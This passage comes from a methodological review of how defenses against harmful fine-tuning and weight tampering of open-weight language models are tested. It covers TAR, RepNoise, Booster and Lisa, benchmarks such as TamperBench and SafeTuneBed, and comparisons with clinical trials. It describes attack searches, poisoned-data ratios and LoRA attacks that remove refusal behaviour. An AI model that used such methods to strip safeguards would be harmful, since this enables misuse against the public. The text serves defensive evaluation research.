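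The first released version of TAR scored very differently depending on how it was tested. With the benchmark's standard question format, its accuracy was near 25%, which suggested that the model had lost the knowledge. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or people identify the answers in its full responses. Accuracy rose above 45% without any further training. Because they made both changes together, the rise can't be credited to either one alone, but it shows that the model had retained more knowledge than the standard test detected. Repeating the standard test would not have revealed this, because accuracy would have stayed near 25%.

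They also found side effects by adding tests. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Test | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, unsafe requests answered (lower is safer) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

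TAR lowers accuracy on MMLU by about 10 points, which some developers might accept if that were the only loss. But it also leaves the model almost useless at school mathematics, often because the output is nonsense, and weakens its existing protection against other dangers, so it answers more unsafe requests of those kinds. These differences are far larger than the uncertainty across the five repeats of each test, which was at most 2.6 points.

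### Replies and later reruns

Qi and colleagues contacted the inventors of both defenses to check their implementations, and thanked several of the inventors for comments. The closest thing to a reply was a second version of TAR, which its inventors released after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The inventors explained that they had removed biology texts mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge. At the inventors' request, Qi and colleagues used the new version for most of their results, including the reruns above.

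The new version no longer gained accuracy in the chat format, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, rose from 3.8 for the undefended model's answers to 5.0 for the first version's and 16.4 for the new version's. In their ICLR abstract, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) still describe TAR as greatly improving resistance to tampering while preserving harmless abilities.

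Rosati and colleagues were less optimistic about defenses in general in their later work. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, they showed that existing defenses struggled severely when the attacker trained with preference feedback instead of example answers. This finding doesn't answer the criticism of RepNoise but, like that criticism, it suggests that defenses can be weak.

A more recent rerun comes from the researchers behind Antibody. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compared RepNoise with BECON, their new defense for open weights. They used a single seed for the main results to save computing time, then repeated two attacks with three seeds. These are the harmful scores, in percent:

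| Attack | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| Longer training | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Larger training steps | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Larger training steps | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise clearly wins both comparisons with the first seed but loses both with either of the other two. Its standard deviations are 14.8 and 20.1 points, several times the 4 points estimated from Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, while BECON's are below 2. A noise estimate from one defense, or from a model with no defense, can therefore be badly wrong for another defense.

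The averages don't establish a winner either. Under longer training, BECON leads by 6.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 8.6 points. Under larger steps, the two are nearly equal. The repeats do support the claim that BECON gives more predictable results in these two settings, which a developer might value even without a better average.

The choice of what to repeat also favors BECON. Nguyen and colleagues say they reran the settings in which RepNoise had beaten BECON, but they reran only the two with the largest gaps, out of four in their main tables. They repeated none of the comparisons that BECON had won. If a team retests only its losses, some will turn into wins by luck, while its lucky wins stay in the table. Repeating every comparison, or a random selection, would avoid this.

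### What repetition leaves open

Reruns can show that a published ranking or a claim of protection depends on luck, but they can't by themselves show which defense is best. Fraser and colleagues tested no defenses, and Qi and colleagues measured RepNoise by its answers to harmful questions but TAR mainly by its knowledge of biology, so their results don't rank the two. Averaging over more seeds also doesn't remove bias, whether from faulty attack code, an unsuitable question format or a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

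A defense with unstable results can still be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may make attacks harder in some cases, and they found that TAR made some attacks less reliable. Comparing that benefit across defenses requires the same attacks and tests for all of them, which Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to provide.

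## What shared benchmarks and attack searches show

A shared benchmark removes many of the differences between papers by testing several defenses with the same models, fine-tuning data, attacks and measures. SafeTuneBed and TamperBench both work this way, but SafeTuneBed averages results over repeated runs, while TamperBench searches for the most harmful model an attacker could produce.

### SafeTuneBed and the effect of the poison ratio

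In SafeTuneBed, a researcher picks a dataset, a defense and a test by name, and the toolkit looks up the matching settings. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated it on seven fine-tuning tasks at poison ratios of 0, 5% and 30%. They kept each task's training schedule the same at all three ratios, so only the share of harmful data changed. The demonstration took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

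The toolkit can't make everything equal, because the defenses differ. For instance, Vaccine's extra stage of refusal training used LoRA corrections on seven kinds of weight matrix, while the other runs used them on two.

On harmless data, attack success was between 12% and 25% for ordinary fine-tuning and Vaccine, depending on the task, but reached 39% for Lisa. When 30% of the data was poisoned, Lisa had the lowest attack success. On Alpaca, for example, it was 18.6% for Lisa and 38.5% for each of the other two.

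Hossain and colleagues don't explain why Lisa did worse on harmless data. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, but this can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini also graded Lisa's answers as more harmful. Perhaps Lisa's safety examples teach refusal less well than Meta's original training did, so alternating between them and the fine-tuning data does some damage when that data is harmless.

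Lisa's advantage on poisoned data also appears on another model. Lu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with 5% to 30% of the data poisoned, and Lisa's harmful score was 26% to 45%, compared with 67% to 71% for ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa's disadvantage on harmless data is less certain, because SafeTuneBed's demonstration used only Llama-2-7b-Chat. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Antibody, Lisa and the other methods hardly differed when the data were harmless.

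If the disadvantage is real, whether to use Lisa depends on who uploads the data. Hossain and colleagues report that when fine-tuning data goes from harmless to 30% poison, attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rises from 13% to about 62% for ordinary fine-tuning and from 17% to 49% for Lisa. Suppose these figures are typical, a share q of uploads contains 30% poison, and the rest are harmless. Average attack success, in percent, is then 13 + 49q for ordinary fine-tuning and 17 + 32q for Lisa, so Lisa has a lower average only if q is above 4/17, or about 24%. A provider that expects far fewer poisoned uploads might still choose Lisa, because people who poison their data are the most likely to use the resulting model for harm.

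### TamperBench's search for the most harmful model

TamperBench grew out of SafeTuneBed and was presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, each with up to about 8 billion weights, to nine types of tampering. Six train the model on harmful examples, two train it on harmless text, and one manipulates its internal representations without changing the weights.

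For each combination of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 configurations, with training runs of up to 1,024 steps. The exception was the attack on internal representations, which used one fixed configuration because each run cost seven to eight times as much. Hossain and colleagues discarded any result that lost more than 10% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and kept the most harmful of the rest:

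reported harm = max { H(t) : U(t) ≥ 0.9 × U(0) }.

Here H(t) is the harmfulness after trial t, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also reflects how specific and convincing the answers are. U(t) is the accuracy after that trial, and U(0) is the same model's accuracy before the attack. Without the accuracy limit, the search would favor some badly damaged models. For example, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning had an accuracy of 18%, down from 59%.

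Each of the 21 models had a worst result above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' inventors had released. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, from 0.88 for the undefended model. But it also reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack, from 45% to about 18%. Some of this loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but accuracy was still only 24% when a language model graded the content of the answers. CRL, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful requests close together, preserved accuracy but lowered the worst result by only 0.01. The other three defenses generally failed to reduce harmfulness.

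Hossain and colleagues also re-implemented seven defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They first checked most of their versions on an easier or previously published test. The last column gives the average over malicious attacks, each at its most harmful setting.

| Defense | Check of the copy | Harmfulness after the attack search |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmfulness after an attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
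| CRL | Success of a prompt-based attack fell from 15% to 5% | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
| SDD | Roughly matched published results, with a learning rate 40 times higher | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
| RSN-Tune | No benefit, with either the new or the original code | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
| TAR | Harmfulness fell from 0.760 to 0.717 | 0.79 against 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
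| CTRL | Harmfulness after an attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, with accuracy of 7% to 9% |
| T-Vaccine | 7% harmful answers, against a published 15% | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, with accuracy of 7% to 9% |

*On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

The copy of Booster worked in an easier test, so its failure under the attack search is probably not due to a programming error. The model lost knowledge after training with CTRL, which rewrites training data to make it safer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the rewriting did the same damage, so the data or the training settings are a more likely cause than the rewriting.

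When used to compare defenses, the accuracy limit ignores any accuracy lost to the defense itself, because U(0) is the accuracy of the defended model. At 8% accuracy, CTRL and T-Vaccine answered about 45 of the 560 test questions correctly, fewer than guessing would give, and the limit allowed an attack to lower that number by only four. High harmfulness scores for these models therefore don't show that an attacker obtained anything useful. Comparing the attacked model with the original, undefended model would fix this, as long as the report also gives the accuracy lost to each defense before any attack.

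### Average and worst case

A clinical trial normally estimates an average effect, because a doctor wants to know how a treatment works across patients. An attacker who can repeat failed runs needs only one success. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack run succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. A defense that halves p to 0.1 lowers that chance to 0.41. After 20 runs the chances are 0.99 and 0.88, so the better defense has lost most of its advantage. However, an attacker still needs 22 runs instead of 11 to reach a 90% chance of success.

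The formula depends heavily on the runs being independent. If a different defense produced released models of which 20% fail every time and 80% never fail, a single attack on a randomly chosen model would again succeed with probability 0.2, but repeating it five times on the same model wouldn't raise that probability. For attacks that use prompts instead of training, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, because similar rates on the first attempt can require very different numbers of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing these attempt budgets before testing and reporting results for a series of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.

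Qi and colleagues argue that security claims should emphasize the worst case. They criticize the original TAR paper for averaging results over 28 attacks in its main table. Twenty of the attacks were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with one dataset, and only two used LoRA, which broke the defense. Suppose the two LoRA attacks restored accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 60% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the level of guessing. The average would be 27.5%, which looks like near-complete protection.

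Worst-case results also have limits, because no finite search can rule out a stronger attack and the worst result is a poor guide to accidental damage. TamperBench keeps the most harmful of up to 40 results even when the training text is harmless, but a developer trying to make a useful model wouldn't choose settings that way. Qi and colleagues accept that protection against weaker threats, such as accidental damage, is progress, provided a defense's inventors say clearly which threat they mean.

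The two views are easier to reconcile if an experiment repeats the whole search. The most harmful result of 40 trials depends partly on luck, but its average over repeated searches is a valid quantity to estimate. TamperBench reports one search for each combination of model and attack, so the variation between searches is unknown. Five searches of 40 trials would take 200 training runs per defense and attack. If the search picks settings at random, researchers can use fewer runs by drawing smaller groups from a single set and averaging the most harmful result from each group. This estimates what an attacker limited to fewer trials would achieve. TamperBench's runs aren't suited to this method because its search uses earlier results to choose later settings.

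### Why every defense must face an equal search

Suppose two defenses are equally good and harmfulness varies across attack settings roughly as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The worst of 40 results is then on average 0.05 higher than the worst of five. If a team tried 40 settings against a rival defense and five against its own, its own defense would appear better by almost as much as TAR's improvement from 0.85 to 0.79.

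In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report attack success rates for TAR and for SEAM, which is meant to make harmful training ruin the model. After one randomly chosen attack setting, attack success was 4% for SEAM and 5% for TAR, but after all 96 settings it was 73% for SEAM and 26% for TAR. If SEAM had faced one setting and TAR all 96, SEAM would have looked much safer.

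An equal search for attacks uses the same number of trials, range of settings and accuracy limit for every defense. The search should also start afresh for each defense, because an attack chosen for working well on the undefended model may exploit one defense's weaknesses but miss another's.

Giving each defense an equal automatic search conflicts with good advice from Qi and colleagues, who want researchers to design attacks around the particular defense they are testing. Their study of how TAR works led them to a more reliable attack on it. That attack gives better evidence about TAR, but it would be unfair to use it to rank TAR below a defense that nobody had studied as closely. A comparison could rank defenses by the equal automatic search and report specially designed attacks separately, with the same amount of expert time spent on each defense.

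### Claims limited to an attacker's budget

A claim that a defense resists a limited attacker can be useful, even though no test can cover every possible attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary ratings for safes, where TL-15 means that a safe withstands an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. In the standard from UL (2009), an American safety organization, this rating covers attacks on the door and front face. TL-15X6 covers the door and the body, and other classes add torches or explosives. A buyer can learn from the rating which attacks the safe was tested against and for how long.

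A comparable claim for a defense would specify the model, the type of attack, the number of harmful examples, the longest training run, the number of trials and the highest acceptable level of harmfulness. It would not cover larger attack budgets, and the evidence suggests that protection often fades as the budget grows.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defenses to four models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, once at each of three learning rates. All 72 resulting models were more harmful than before this training, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. A defended model can get worse and still be safer than an undefended one after the same attack, so this increase alone doesn't show that the defenses were useless. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are stronger evidence against them. At the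 highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

Only VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples a model handles worst, held within this budget, and only on Zephyr-7B, where it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. However, the defended model started with an accuracy of 42.5% on general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each experiment with a single seed, so they can't tell how much of VAA's success was luck. Their curves also don't show how well the defenses would hold against shorter attacks, because the learning rate followed a schedule planned for the full three passes. Testing a smaller budget would require new runs with their own schedules.

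A claim that a defense withstands attacks up to a certain budget is more useful if someone enforces that budget. A fine-tuning service can cap the length of training and the number of jobs per customer, and may filter out most of the harmful data. Some defenses look better within such limits. In TamperBench, a tuned version of Booster worked well on Qwen3-8B when the attack had at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Nobody can impose these caps on someone who has downloaded the weights, and one successful attacker can share the result with everyone. For open weights, a budget claim can therefore only describe the resources an attack would need.

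### Which models and tasks the results cover

More seeds or test prompts make a result more precise for the models tested, but provide little information about other models. In TamperBench, the re-implemented TAR reduced average harmfulness by 0.06 on one model and had no effect on two others. If these three were a random sample of models, the average benefit would be 0.02, with a rough 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. That interval is too narrow, because two of the three are versions of Llama-3-8B and aren't really independent. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also found that existing defenses behaved inconsistently across three models.

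Patterns in undefended models don't hold reliably across model families either. Qwen3 models with chat training were generally less harmful after tampering than the corresponding base models, but the opposite was true for Llama 3. Differences in model size can also make harmfulness scores misleading. The smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version, although the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

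Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on larger models, with 30 trials each. After harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so size alone gave no protection. They didn't test any defenses at this scale.

The fine-tuning task matters most for developers and services, who need the model to learn something. Entesari and Fazlyab found that, with Qwen-3.5-4B, their method had the lowest harm on film reviews and news topics, and its accuracy was only a few points below the best rival's. On school mathematics, models defended with Safe LoRA and AsFT had the lowest harm but had barely learned the task, with accuracy near 15%. A benchmark of only easy classification tasks would not have shown this trade-off. TamperBench doesn't test it either, because its accuracy limit applies to general knowledge and its attackers aren't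 trying to teach the model a legitimate task.

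## Choosing and tuning the rival method

TamperBench runs an equally thorough search for attacks against every defense. But defenses and ordinary fine-tuning also have settings, and a rival method with bad settings is easy to beat under any attack. Drug trials have the same problem when the rival drug is given at the wrong dose.

### What a control group can show

ICH is the body through which European, Japanese and American regulators agree on common rules. Its guide *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000) describes five types of control group, each with a rough counterpart in tests of defenses.

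| Control | In a drug trial | In a test of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | A treatment that looks identical but lacks the drug | The same extra safety training, without the rest of the defense |
| No treatment | No drug and no dummy pill | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Dose | Other doses of the same drug | Other strengths of the same defense |
| Active | A different drug that works | A rival defense |
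| External | Patients from outside the trial, often from the past | Scores copied from another paper |

Some defenses come with extra safety training. A placebo arm, in which a model gets the extra training without the rest of the defense, shows how much of the benefit comes from that training. Entesari and Fazlyab had no such arm, although they gave Vaccine much more safety training than the undefended model.

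Copying a rival's score from its original paper is the weakest option. A copied score is like an external control in a clinical trial, which ICH reserves for treatments with dramatic effects on diseases with a highly predictable course. ICH also warns that externally controlled trials tend to overestimate the benefit. The harmfulness of undefended models is far from predictable, since it varied more than fourfold across the three papers that tested GSM8K at a poison ratio of 10%.

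A paper needs to test a rival method if it claims to beat existing defenses, but not if it claims only to reduce harm. Clinical trials need an active comparator, meaning an existing treatment to compare against, for two reasons. They usually need one when a proven treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, which has no equivalent in tests of defenses. They also need one to show which of two treatments is better, and this reason does apply to defenses.

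For a fair comparison between drugs, ICH advises checking whether the rival's dose was too low if it seems ineffective, or too high if it has bad side effects. Beating a rival at too low a dose still shows that the new drug works, as long as the rival isn't harmful, but not that it's better than the rival at its proper dose. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defense on Qwen-3.5-4B, so a method could beat both there without helping.

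### Sponsored drug trials and the wrong dose

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies had helped pay for 33 of them. The researchers took 30 abstracts from the sponsored trials, hid the names and doses of the drugs, and asked two physicians which drug came out ahead. The physicians chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who paid. The sponsor's drug also won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, so peer review made no visible difference.

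Some of the doses looked unfair. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses and in some trials allowed up to 12. Trials often limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20.

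Some sponsors also failed to say whether they had excluded patients who hadn't responded to the older drug. Enrolling many such patients favors the newer drug, and ICH notes that the trial's result doesn't apply to patients in general. Testing defenses on a model where the main rival is known to fail creates the same bias.

Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove these choices changed the results. Another possible explanation is that companies run mostly trials they expect to win, or don't publish the ones they lose. But separate evidence suggests that dose can determine which drug does better. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies, found clozapine superior to risperidone when the clozapine dose was above 400 milligrams a day. Heres and colleagues had criticized several trials in which the average clozapine dose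 was below that.

The pattern extends beyond antipsychotics. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco and colleagues (2015) found that the odds of a favorable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 3.2 times as high with a non-inferiority or equivalence design (1.5 to 6.6). Of the 57 industry-funded trials with these designs, 55 had favorable results. This doesn't prove bias, because a company may have good reason to expect that its drug is about as good as the rival. But the rarity of unfavorable results is a reason for caution when borrowing the non-inferiority design to compare defenses.

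### Better settings without a defense

Ordinary fine-tuning is also a rival, and its settings can matter a great deal. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless instruction set Dolly. With ordinary settings, 16.0% of the model's answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench contained no refusal phrase and were counted as unsafe.

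Kim and colleagues then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update and so acts much like a larger batch. With the best combination and no special defense, 4.6% of answers were unsafe. Smaller learning rates and larger batches generally reduced unsafe answers, as Qi and colleagues had found in 2023. Kim and colleagues trained for more passes to make up for the slower learning.

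They also proposed a defense called EMA, which averages the weights during training and is intended to keep the model close to the original. The table shows attack success on AdvBench after training on Dolly, with the score on complex but harmless prompts in brackets (both in percent):

| Model | Ordinary settings | Tuned settings | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 (80.5) | 4.6 (74.8) | 2.5 (80.0) |
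| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 (88.6) | 13.3 (80.0) | 3.1 (87.6) |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 (82.9) | 18.3 (77.6) | 1.5 (78.6) |

On Llama, EMA lowers attack success by 13.5 points compared with ordinary settings but by only 2.1 points, or 11 answers out of 520, compared with tuned settings. Comparing EMA only with ordinary settings would make its benefit look six times as large. EMA keeps a larger lead on the other two models, about 10 points on Qwen and 17 on Phi.

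Tuning lowered the score on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points, a loss that EMA mostly avoided on Llama and Qwen. The table has no measure of spread, and Kim and colleagues don't mention in the main text a separate set of harmful prompts for choosing the settings. If they chose the settings using the same prompts they report results on, the tuned results are somewhat too favorable.

A bigger problem is that utility was measured mainly with MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in general. On Dolly, tuning raised the score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. That is reassuring, but MT-Bench can't show whether the model learned what was in Dolly. Settings that barely change a model would preserve its refusals and might also preserve its MT-Bench score.

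### Choosing settings by task accuracy

Settings under which the model learns nothing are easier to rule out when the task has checkable answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose choosing settings by accuracy on held-out examples of the task, as most practitioners do.

A June 2026 paper begins with Safe LoRA and another well-known defense, SaLoRA, which tries to preserve the model's internal activity on safety prompts during LoRA training. The original experiments on the two defenses differed in the layers trained, LoRA rank, learning rate, number of training passes, harmful questions and judges, so their published scores can't show which defense is better.

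Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't test SaLoRA, but they compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they tried two ranks and two choices of layers, and saved the model after each of five passes. This gave them 20 versions to choose from. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, in percent:

| Method | Version chosen for | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
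|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| LoRA | Accuracy | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| Safe LoRA | Accuracy | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Safe LoRA | Safety | 49.7 | 2.5 |

Safe LoRA can look excellent or nearly useless depending on how its settings are chosen. With settings chosen for accuracy, it more than halves the harmful answers and lowers accuracy by less than a point. Choosing them for safety instead improves safety by another 0.7 points, but the model loses most of what it gained from fine-tuning.

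The choice also affects how often Safe LoRA wins. The most accurate version of Safe LoRA gave fewer harmful answers than the most accurate version of LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The safest version of Safe LoRA did so in 15. The second comparison is unfair because Safe LoRA had 20 chances at a low harmful score, while nobody looked for the safest version of LoRA. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such a search might have closed part of the gap.

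Harmfulness also varied with the number of training passes, generally rising during the first one or two and then falling, while accuracy usually kept rising. A study that stopped after one pass would probably find more damage than a developer would after training until accuracy stopped improving.

### Tuning the defenses in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested what tuning does for the defenses themselves. Their re-implemented defenses, most of which had failed, used default settings from the original papers. Since inventors had designed several of them for weaker threats, Hossain and colleagues added an easier attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They then tuned two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR called TAR-V, on three models:

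1. They tried 40 configurations of the weak attack on the undefended model and kept the most damaging one.
2. They tried 30 configurations of the defense against that attack and kept the one that left the model least harmful.
3. They searched again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on the tuned defense.

The last step guards against a defense that resists only the attack used for tuning.

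Under the weak attack, tuning lowered Booster's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. TAR-V's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned versions also lost less accuracy than the defaults in five of six cases, although tuning selected only for low harmfulness. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro with tuned Booster, compared with 14 with the default.

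A new method that scored 0.30 under the weak attack on Qwen3-8B would easily beat default Booster but clearly lose to tuned Booster. The strong attack still defeated both defenses, and every version scored at least 0.82. Other settings might still help against the strong attack, because Hossain and colleagues chose theirs using only the weak one.

The range of the search matters as well as the number of trials. Hossain and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20 for Booster's strength setting, λ. This range includes Entesari and Fazlyab's value of 5 but not Akram and colleagues' 0.001. A search confined to values near 0.001 could run hundreds of trials without testing Booster at full strength.

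### Which rivals to include

These results suggest four arms for a fair test. What they contain depends on whether the defender controls the fine-tuning.

| Arm | The defender controls fine-tuning | An attacker holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning, tuned for safety and utility | The original model, after a full attack search |
| Cheap method | Safety examples mixed into the fine-tuning data | Extra refusal training before release |
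| Strong rival | The best published defense available to the defender | The best published defense that acts before release |
| New method | Same tuning budget as the rivals | Same tuning budget as the rivals |

The tuned version of ordinary fine-tuning belongs only in the middle column. Kim and colleagues also trained on ten examples written to make a model obey every request, and better settings cut attack success from 45.8% to zero. A fine-tuning service could impose those settings, but an attacker who has the weights wouldn't use them.

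Tuning for both safety and utility requires a rule for trading one against the other. One option is to choose, for each method, the settings s that solve

minimize H(s) subject to U(s) ≥ U* − d,

where H is the harmful score, U is accuracy on the task, and U* is the best accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning reached in its own search. The allowed loss d is fixed beforehand. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' GSM8K example, U* is 68.5%. With d at 2 points, the rule accepts the Safe LoRA version with 67.8% accuracy and rejects the one with 49.7%. If none of a method's settings qualify, the study should say so and report the most accurate one. To avoid flattering the winner, the search should also use different harmful prompts and seeds from the final test.

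An arm with ordinary settings is also worth keeping, because it shows how much damage there was to prevent and because many developers will use settings like these.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data is the obvious simple method to compare against. When Kim and colleagues did this with Dolly, they got 25 unsafe answers out of 520, almost the same as the 24 they got by tuning. On Alpaca, mixing gave 51 and tuning gave 42. A-GEM, a more elaborate method that adjusts each update so that it doesn't conflict with the safety examples, gave only three on Dolly, but its MT-Bench score was 3.81, compared with 4.30 for simple mixing. Readers can see this trade-off only because the comparison includes the simpler method.

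The rival method should use the same safety examples as the new method, or at least as many of the same kind, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the data. The share of safety examples should be tuned along with the other settings. Kim and colleagues report results for tuning and for mixing in safety examples separately, but a developer could do both, and the combination may well be the hardest low-effort rival to beat. A study could then borrow the add-on design from medicine, giving every model tuned settings and safety examples and adding the new defense to half of the models.

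The strongest published defense is hard to identify because published results disagree so much. A useful standard is ICH's requirement for non-inferiority trials, that the established drug should have regularly beaten a placebo in similar trials. For GSM8K at a poison ratio of 10%, Lisa meets this standard better than Booster, since Lisa did better than using no defense in all three papers and Booster did so in only one. But Lisa did badly on harmless data in SafeTuneBed, so the choice has to match the threat. When the evidence is mixed, a team could tune two or three candidates on a practice task and use the best one in the main test.

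The tuning budget should cover the number of trials, the computing time and the range of each setting. Each defense's first trial should use its inventors' recommended settings, so that the search selects settings that do at least as well in tuning. Even with an equal budget, the new method keeps some advantage because its inventors have probably already tried many versions. They can reduce this advantage by freezing the code before the search and tuning on a model and task they haven't used before.

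### Objections to an equal tuning budget

An equal number of trials tends to favor methods with fewer settings. Suppose each important setting works well in only a third of its range, and the settings don't affect each other. With one important setting, 30 random trials will almost certainly include a good value. With four, only one combination in 81 is good, and the chance of finding at least one is

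1 − (80/81)³⁰ ≈ 31%.

This may be a problem for Booster, which had 12 settings in TamperBench's search. Safe LoRA adds only one setting, a threshold, to those of ordinary LoRA.

However, a defense that is hard to set up is worse for its users, so the result should reflect some of this disadvantage. The study can reduce the rest by starting from the recommended settings and asking the inventors in advance which settings matter most. It can then report each method's best result after 1, 5, 10 and 20 tuning trials. If Booster loses after five trials but wins after 20, developers can decide whether the extra tuning is worth it.

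The same number of trials can also take different amounts of computing time. Safe LoRA acts after fine-tuning, so trying another threshold requires a new test but no new training. Booster has to repeat its safety training for each trial. I would give each method the same number of trials in the main comparison, because that is easier to check, and report computing time alongside the results.

A more practical objection is that tuning takes too much compute. Kim and colleagues call a full search of settings computationally prohibitive and present EMA as an alternative that needs little compute and works with fixed settings. For small models, though, the amount of compute looks manageable. If one trial takes an hour including the test, four arms with 20 trials each take 80 hours, compared with about 200 for SafeTuneBed's demonstration. Tests for released weights take far more compute, because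 researchers must also attack every defended model. If the final searches in TamperBench's experiment also used 40 trials each, tuning one defense on one model took about 140 training runs, in addition to the shared search on the undefended model.

The first few tuning trials bring most of the benefit. If results vary across settings roughly as a bell curve, the best of five trials is on average 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of 20 is 1.9 better, and the best of 80 is 2.4 better. A team with little money could therefore give every method five tuning trials, or tune none of them. If it tunes none, the new method also has to run with settings chosen earlier for another model and task, as its rivals do.

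Default results are worth showing, and some researchers may consider them more realistic than tuned results because most users run the defaults. A small company that downloads Booster, for example, may never change λ, so it can expect results close to the default ones. But researchers who use defaults for this reason must also use them for the new method, including on models its inventors didn't use to choose those defaults. Lu and colleagues used defaults only for the rivals.

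Official settings can also be out of date. Heres and colleagues criticized drug trials that took their dose ranges from the manufacturer's package insert, because later research had sometimes found better doses. Developers also have a reason to tune for accuracy, so they don't always keep the defaults. A comparison can report both default and tuned results, as Hossain and colleagues do, but a claim that one method is better should be based on the tuned results.

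## Choosing what to measure

Equal tuning makes a comparison fairer, but the winner can still depend on the measure, as it did in the comparison of Booster with Akram and colleagues' merged method. A study therefore needs to name its primary endpoint in advance. This is the one outcome on which its main conclusion rests. Everything else it reports, such as a second safety test or the computing time, is a secondary endpoint. Secondary endpoints help readers understand the main result, but they can't replace the primary endpoint if its result is disappointing.

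### Stating exactly what to estimate

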